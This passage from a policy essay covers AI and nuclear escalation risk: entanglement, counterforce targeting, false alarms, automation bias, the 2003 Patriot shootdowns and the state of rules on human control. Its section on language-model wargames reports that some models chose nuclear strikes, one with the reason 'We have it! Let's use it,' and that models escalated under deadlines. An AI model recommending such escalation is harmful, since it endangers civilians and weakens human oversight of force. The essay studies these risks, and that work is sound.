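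The same speed does much less harm when armies use it to assess an incident. A staff that learns within minutes whose drone crossed the line, and why, has the rest of the day to talk. The danger in the drone example comes from shortening the time between detecting a target and firing.

### Conventional strikes on shared command systems

"Escalation through Entanglement" (2018), by the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, examines another route to nuclear war. Acton uses "entanglement" to mean that conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces and their control systems, partly because nuclear and conventional forces share some of those systems. American early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles in a regional war and help defences intercept them. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack these satellites to help its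 conventional missiles get through.

American leaders might mistake this for the opening move of a nuclear attack. Even if they believed that China planned no such attack, they might fear that they would soon lose their means of finding and destroying Chinese nuclear missiles, and decide to use them while they still could. The United States has also openly threatened escalation. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the country might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

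Targeting software can make such an attack more likely without anyone intending it. A program that ranks targets by how much they help the enemy's air defence will put a key radar high on the list, even if the radar also warns of nuclear attack. If a headquarters strikes 300 targets a day and one in 1,000 also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, it will hit one of these about every three days. Horowitz and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon might strike part of a regional command network with links to the nuclear one, or that a self-spreading cyber tool might accidentally enter a nuclear network.

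Software could also prevent these mistakes. Once an intelligence officer has marked a site as nuclear, a program can keep it off every target list more reliably than tired staff can. But governments keep secret which of their bunkers, cables and satellites carry nuclear orders, because a rival that knew which sites to avoid would also know where to aim in a nuclear war. As a result, the enemy's officers often do not know which sites to mark.

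### Attacks meant to disable missiles before launch

A state that could find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles before launch would suffer almost no damage if it struck first. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two political scientists, argue that better sensors, more accurate weapons and artificial intelligence are bringing this capability closer. They suggest that satellites passing over a country's roads every 24 minutes, combined with drones watching from a distance, could track mobile missile launchers.

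Horowitz and colleagues doubt it. By the next pass, a truck driving at 40 km per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 800 square kilometres. Drones might keep watch between passes, but the enemy would jam them, shoot at them and set out decoys.

The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's launchers. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 95 percent per launcher, that chance falls to 0.6 percent, and on average five launchers survive, any one of which could destroy a city.

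Missile submarines are even harder to target, because an attacker has to detect, identify and track every one of them and bring weapons within range of them all at about the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited battery power, while gliders that can stay out for much longer are too slow to follow a submarine. Messages travel slowly and only short distances under water, so the drones would need relays on the surface or in the air, which the enemy could jam.

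These judgments date from 2019. Software has since become much better at interpreting blurred images of trucks and faint sounds in the sea, but it does not make batteries last longer or help radio signals travel through water. The technical argument has therefore probably weakened more for trucks than for submarines.

Leaders who wrongly believe that an enemy's computers can find their missiles may still respond by raising alert levels or delegating launch authority. Countries with small arsenals and few submarines have the most reason to worry. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects the effect of artificial intelligence on stability to depend fundamentally on whether states can retaliate after a first strike. That fits the model, in which secure retaliation keeps D1 high whatever the software does.

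### Games played by people

Researchers have used games to study these routes to war because there are no real cases. In the RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), people played out a crisis between states with many autonomous weapons. Players used different autonomy settings to signal how committed they were, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that nobody intended. In its summary, RAND also attributes the escalation to differences between machine decisions and human understanding, and to how little experience anyone has with such weapons.

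The first result is more interesting because a commander who switches a weapon to automatic to look resolute also gives up some control over what happens next, so the signal creates part of the danger it is supposed to prevent. But a single game can show only that this is possible, not how often it would happen. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

In a later tabletop game run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense. Rules that only one side follows can still help, because if two drones can collide when both behave unpredictably, making one of them predictable prevents some collisions.

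### Games played by language models

Language models can play many more wargames than generals can, and they write out their reasoning. They could also influence a real war, even without controlling a missile. In RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn pointed out that a program could simply advise people on escalation.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five now-obsolete models. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for fourteen turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyber attack and one with no incident. The researchers ran each scenario ten times for each model.

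Every action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Every model's average score rose between the start and the end of every scenario, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 was the most erratic of the four models trained to be safe and helpful, and its score in the scenario without an incident rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and once gave as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

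Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept, and a later study suggests that the results depend heavily on the instructions the models receive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple interventions to such a game and reported substantially less escalation.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing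 a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident.

| | Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Payne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Eight copies of one model | Two models, or two copies of one |
| Games | 150 | 21 |
| Nuclear use | GPT-4 and Claude 2.0: none; GPT-3.5 and Llama 2: 0.1–0.2% of actions; GPT-4 without safety training: about 7% | At least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of games; a side reached full nuclear war three times |
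| How a player wins | No winner | By gaining enough territory |

The two columns do not show that models became more warlike. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins, so a player who wants to win has a good reason to escalate. Payne emphasises that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, and that nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. He suggests that models may lack the human horror of nuclear weapons. He may be right, but the rules could explain much of the same behaviour, and no people played the game for comparison.

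Deadlines had the most striking effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars to the accident rule, after the model had chosen something slightly less extreme, but in several footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice. Gemini started one full nuclear war, and did so deliberately.

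In the games with a deadline, the model was told that a loss on the last turn would be final, but it did not have less time to think. The result therefore doesn't show how short missile flight times affect decisions. The model's situation was closer to that of a government that expects to lose a war by a set date than to that of a president with twelve minutes to decide. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, so other differences between the scenarios may have caused part of the change.

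Payne's results are still useful to a headquarters that is choosing a model. GPT-5.2 would have passed a safety test without deadlines, so testers should run the same crisis with and without a deadline, and have the model play each side. The percentages are much less useful, because Payne wrote the rules, made accidents common and let the models act without advisers, allies or a public.

On a real staff, an officer might ask a model for five responses to an attack, discard three and take two to the commander, who might choose neither. The model's aggression would then affect the decision mainly through the options it included or left out. Measuring that effect would require giving human staffs the same crisis and randomly assigning them to work with or without the model's advice.

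## What human oversight can still do, and the rules that protect it

A commander who picks between two options from a language model is overseeing it, at least on paper. Whether the oversight is real depends on four things that the commander may or may not have:

- time to consider the recommendation before it takes effect;
- information that did not pass through the same software;
- authority to refuse, without ruining a career by using it;
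- a workable alternative, so that refusing is not the same as giving up.

Human oversight depends on time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and the ability to wait without losing the means to respond. If one is missing, the other three help much less. The crew of a ship with 14 seconds to stop a missile has the authority to refuse to fire but no time to find out whether it should. A targeting officer may have an hour for each target and still see only what the software put on the map. A president with twelve minutes, two kinds of sensor and sole authority may still feel forced to fire if waiting would mean losing the whole arsenal.

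Officials usually promise only a "human in the loop". In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* objected that it is unclear what meaningful control means when leaders rely on software-generated assessments or need software to keep up with fast-moving events.

### Approving, vetoing and setting conditions

Requiring an officer to approve each action is the strongest form of control, because nothing happens if the officer is confused, asleep or dead. It weakens as the number of actions to approve grows. At the pace American officials reported for most of the Iran campaign, about 320 targets a day, a single approving post staffed around the clock would have four and a half minutes for each target. That is long enough to look at a picture, but often too short to ask somebody who knows the place. A headquarters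 can share the work among several officers, but faster software reduces the time for each target again unless the staff grows too.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as a warning about acting on assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Whatever part software played, the person who approved the strike needed a second source that could have identified the building.

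An officer who can only veto a shot approves it by doing nothing. If the countdown lasts 20 seconds and the officer needs 15 to work out what the display means, 5 seconds remain for the decision. The officer may also have to notice one bad shot among hundreds of good ones, after watching for months without needing to intervene.

Setting conditions in advance lets people make the judgement before a crisis, when engineers can test the conditions and lawyers can argue over them. Nobody can do either in 20 seconds. But the people who write the conditions can't know the exact circumstances in which the machine will apply them. Perimeter reportedly relies partly on preset conditions, although most accounts say an officer makes the final decision.

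| | Approval of each action | Veto over automatic action | Conditions set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Until the target moves or the missile lands | The length of the countdown | Plenty beforehand, none afterwards |
| Independent information | Possible, if the officer has another source | Rarely, because checking takes too long | Only what planners knew beforehand |
| Authority to refuse | The officer can simply not approve | The officer has to act to stop it | Leaders can leave the system off |
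| Workable alternative | Look again, or choose another target | Switch to approving each shot | Rely on people to respond |

### Four false alarms

The best-known cases of people refusing to believe a machine come from nuclear warning. Much of the public record on the alarms of 1979 and 1980 comes from an October 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. Accounts of the Soviet case come mainly from interviews and memoirs.

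| Date | What the machine reported | Cause | How people checked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A large missile attack, from a new American radar in Greenland | Radar echoes from the moon, rising over Norway | Officers noted that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York | Apparently minutes; the timing is poorly documented |
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack, on screens at several American command centres | Exercise data had entered the live computer | Officers contacted the warning sites directly, and none had detected a launch | About six minutes |
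| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then 220, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | Screens at different command centres disagreed, and the sensors showed nothing | Minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more, from a Soviet satellite | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | The duty officer thought five missiles too few for an attack; ground radars later showed nothing | A few minutes to judge, perhaps 15 to confirm |

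In 1960 a computer mistook a radar echo from the moon for a missile attack. The echo took about 2.6 seconds to return, nearly a hundred times longer than one from a missile 4,000 km away, but the computer had no rule for rejecting it because nobody had thought of the moon. Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado could doubt the warning without understanding the fault, because they knew the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States while its leader was in New York.

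The check in 1979 worked because the fault was in a computer at headquarters and officers could reach the sensors without going through it. By the time they finished, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. In 1980, the network constantly sent test messages with a zero in the space for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip, which reportedly cost 46 cents, changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers eventually traced it to the chip.

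In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors by telephone that a missile warning was false. His job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch missiles, so the popular account, in which he saved the world by disobeying orders and refusing to launch, overstates his role. The alarm apparently also reached higher headquarters automatically, and officers there would have wanted confirmation from ground radar before advising the leadership to fire. Russia told the United Nations in 2006 that neither superpower could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. That claim is self-serving, but it is consistent with what researchers know about Soviet procedure.

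Petrov still deserves a good deal of credit. Relations with Washington were very bad that month, the satellite system rated its own warning as highly reliable, and he later put the odds that it was real at about even. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have started from a much worse position. Most of the finer details come from interviews Petrov gave years later, and his accounts vary.

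In all four cases, officers had enough time to get evidence from outside the machine that raised the alarm, and that evidence settled the matter. The cases don't show that people will always succeed, because a failure might have left no survivors to record it.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), the highest reading on the American warning display in 1960 meant 99.9 percent certainty of an attack. Such a figure is easy to misunderstand.

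Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 percent of real attacks, and raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of the cases it examines in which there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability:

chance that the alarm is real = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the prior. In quiet times the prior might be 1 in 100,000. Out of 10 million cases, 100 would then be real attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If a crisis raises the prior to 1 in 100, the same 10 million cases include 100,000 attacks, and about 91 percent of the alarms are real, even though the system's detection and false-alarm rates have not changed.

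A second sensor with the same error rates would change the quiet case just as much. It would confirm nearly all of the 100 real alarms but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 91 percent of the alarms that both sensors raised would be real.

| | One sensor raises an alarm | Both sensors raise an alarm | The second sensor is working and detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times, prior 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.001% |
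| Crisis, prior 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 1% |

In the crisis row, a single alarm means an attack is 91 percent likely to be real, so a leader who fires on it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once in eleven times. With time to check the second sensor, the leader would be almost certain either that the attack is real or that it is not. But ground radars detect gliders so close to impact that this check may come too late.

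The second sensor has to be independent, though. If half of the events that cause a false alarm on the satellite also cause one on the radar, the chance that a double alarm in quiet times is real falls from 91 percent to about 2 percent. In 1979 screens at several command centres agreed because they were all showing the output of one computer, so their agreement was not evidence that the warning was real.

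The prior is also only an estimate. A frightened government might put it at 1 in 100 when 1 in 10,000 would be more accurate, and would then treat an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real as though the chance were 91 percent. Hart and Goldwater's count of past warnings can help correct such an estimate. Over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980, 147 warnings were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible threats, about two a week, and none was an attack.

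Better software could lower the false-alarm rate. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. If such a program cut false alarms to a tenth of their current number, the chance that a single alarm in quiet times was real would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. This would help, but an independent second sensor achieves much more. The two improvements also address different faults. A program that recognised missile launches might have rejected the sunlit clouds of 1983, but it could easily have accepted the exercise data of 1979, which engineers had made to look like an attack.

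Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which takes knowledge of politics and of what the other side's forces are doing. Asking where Khrushchev was in 1960 was a way to judge how likely an attack was before taking the warning itself into account.

### Why people stop checking

Psychologists divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

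In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch an automated aid's mistakes. They had students fly a simple simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the students knew that the ordinary gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed about 59 percent of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

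Professionals, who have more to lose than students in a laboratory, have also done badly. In a related experiment with airline pilots, the simulator displayed a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who saw it shut the engine down, and about two thirds of them later remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there. An officer's account of why a warning looked convincing may also be unreliable.

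Adding a second person does not seem to reduce automation bias. When Skitka and her colleagues compared pairs with people working alone, the pairs made omission and commission errors just as often. Training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The two-person rule for American nuclear crews protects well against a rogue officer, but it may do little against a misleading screen that both officers can see.

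Knowledge of artificial intelligence helps human oversight only when it is substantial. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or a program. People who knew nothing about artificial intelligence were slightly suspicious of the program. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Officers who have taken only a short course may therefore be the most at risk of relying too much on such programs.

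Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them as an attacker would. Independent human judgement helps catch a machine's mistakes only if the person is calm enough and has enough time to read the evidence properly.

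### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people in them. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's friendly identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that other units had.

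The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and no independent information. They also thought a missile was coming for them, which made holding fire look like a poor alternative. The inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and that the computer's criteria for this type of missile were too broad for Iraq.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its computer mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not meant to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officers' power to veto the launch was of little use because they did not realise they needed to use it.

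The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, giving the computers possibly millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. As in the nuclear example, harmless cases so outnumbered real attacks that even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several mistakes.

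### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule on conventional weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. A program such as Maven mostly falls outside the directive because it only recommends targets and is not a weapon.

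Congress has mainly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence act for 2024 required the department to tell Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 called for yearly reports on autonomous weapons that the department approves or deploys. The 2025 act also contains the policy statement about positive human action on nuclear weapons, but the statement sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it expired when that Congress ended.

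In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive branch committed the United States to keeping "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he first suggested such a statement at the White House in 2021, Defense Department officials wondered why anybody would do otherwise. He said the statement got into the review partly because those officials had bigger worries. Britain and France adopted similar wording later in 2022.

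The word "informing" matters because it could cover warning, targeting and advice as well as the order to fire. It is missing from the statement the United States and China made on 16 November 2024, which affirmed that people should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, said on ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, because it was the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. It was still unusual, since China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. Scharre and Depp called it a valuable first step in War on the Rocks.

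The UN General Assembly tried to go further on 1 December 2025. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems, including those that use artificial intelligence. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines to that effect and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* adds that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

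The nuclear states seem fairly comfortable promising that people will make the final decision, but much less willing to accept outside rules on everything that leads up to it. These votes are not evidence that nine governments want machines to start nuclear wars. Three of the opponents had already made their own pledges, and they may have disliked the resolution's demand covering whole command systems or its call to publish doctrine. India abstained, but in October 2026 it told the Assembly's disarmament committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* treats the split between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the main limits on the resolution. The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for the session that began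 in autumn 2026.

The review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure mostly to a quarrel between the United States and Iran, not to artificial intelligence. But it also reports that the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. InDepthNews reports that the final version omitted the language on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. Even an agreed document would not have covered India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left. The next review is due in 2031.

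Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have produced little more. According to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but not to make it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

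| Rule or statement | Whom it binds | What it leaves out | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The US military, unless officials waive or rewrite it | Software that only warns, ranks or advises | Partly, through reports to Congress |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The US executive branch, as policy; a later president can drop it | What counts as a "critical" action | No |
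| 2025 defence act, nuclear policy statement | States US policy, without a penalty | Limits on warning, targeting and advice | Hardly, because the detailed rules are secret |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Nobody legally | Everything before the decision itself | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody legally | A definition of human control, and any inspection | No; reporting is voluntary |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review, 2026 | Nobody, since it produced no document | All of it | Nothing to verify |
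| Geneva talks, 2026 | Participants agreed only to keep talking | Binding limits, for now | Nothing to verify |

Human oversight would be hard to verify even with better diplomacy. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether an officer reads a recommendation before approving it. Inspectors at a command centre might watch a person make the final choice, but the government could change the software by the next morning. No government would let a rival study its warning programs closely, because the rival would also learn how to fool them.

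Meanwhile armed forces are using more software in the stages that the narrow pledges omit. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that artificial intelligence was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to analyse and interpret large streams of data. That seems to conflict with Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear uses have been given lower priority. Both could be right, because Strategic Command does a lot of office work and intelligence analysis that is not closely tied to launch orders. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement how closely the command's use of AI is tied to them.

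### Making control practical

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent and periodic check that a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed countries to hold them and to add artificial intelligence to the subjects they cover. It thinks reviewers can no longer safely assume, as they once could, that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that people remain central to decisions, or that engineers can test the equipment adequately.

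A review could also measure oversight. Reviewers might secretly insert 100 wrong recommendations into a long exercise and count how many the officers rejected. If they rejected 60, their true rejection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent, which is much more informative than a promise that a human is in the loop. The reviewers could then give half of the officers more time and the other half a second source of information, and see which helped more.

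A secret review can still fix a fault that nobody else hears about, although a government will choose reviewers it trusts, keep their findings classified and perhaps ignore them. Software also changes too fast for a two-year review to keep up, but a government can repeat the exercise with hidden errors after each major update. A country does not have to wait for its rivals, since it gains from avoiding its own accidents whatever they do. The harder problem is that the governments with the least reliable warning systems may be the least willing to invite critics in.

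Longer decision time would help with every part of the test. Since 1998, India has put forward a resolution calling on states to take nuclear weapons off alert and remove the targets stored in them. Podvig's objection applies here too, because such measures leave vulnerable missiles as vulnerable as before, and removing the targets adds little time if computers can restore them in ten seconds. A government could instead keep its missiles on alert and adopt a rule that nobody may recommend a launch until a second, independent kind of sensor has reported.

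An enemy could exploit such a rule by destroying the radar first. The rule therefore has to distinguish a working radar that detects nothing, which is strong evidence against an attack, from a radar that has stopped sending data. The loss of contact might mean an attack, a cyber intrusion or a power cut. A country with submarines at sea can wait to find out which, but one that relies on a few missiles in known places may not believe it can. For that country, making the weapons harder to destroy would probably do more to preserve human control than any rule about sensors.

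Separate data channels are cheaper. In 1979 officers could ask the warning sites what they had detected, and the answer did not pass through the faulty computer. If software combines all the sensor data into a single picture, a command centre can preserve that check by also sending the satellite and radar data over separate links to separate displays, with people trained to read them. Ideally those people would give their judgement before seeing the combined picture, since the pilots who misremembered the engine fire had seen the message first.

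Operators can view each sensor's data separately and still keep the combined picture, which can reveal a faint attack that no single sensor would show. Arguing over a disagreement between screens would take minutes, but the disagreement is a useful warning that something may be broken. Separate channels also need more trained staff, which suits a large bunker better than a mobile post with six people on duty. Between India and Pakistan, where a missile might take seven minutes to arrive, even the best arrangement of screens would leave hardly any time to compare them.
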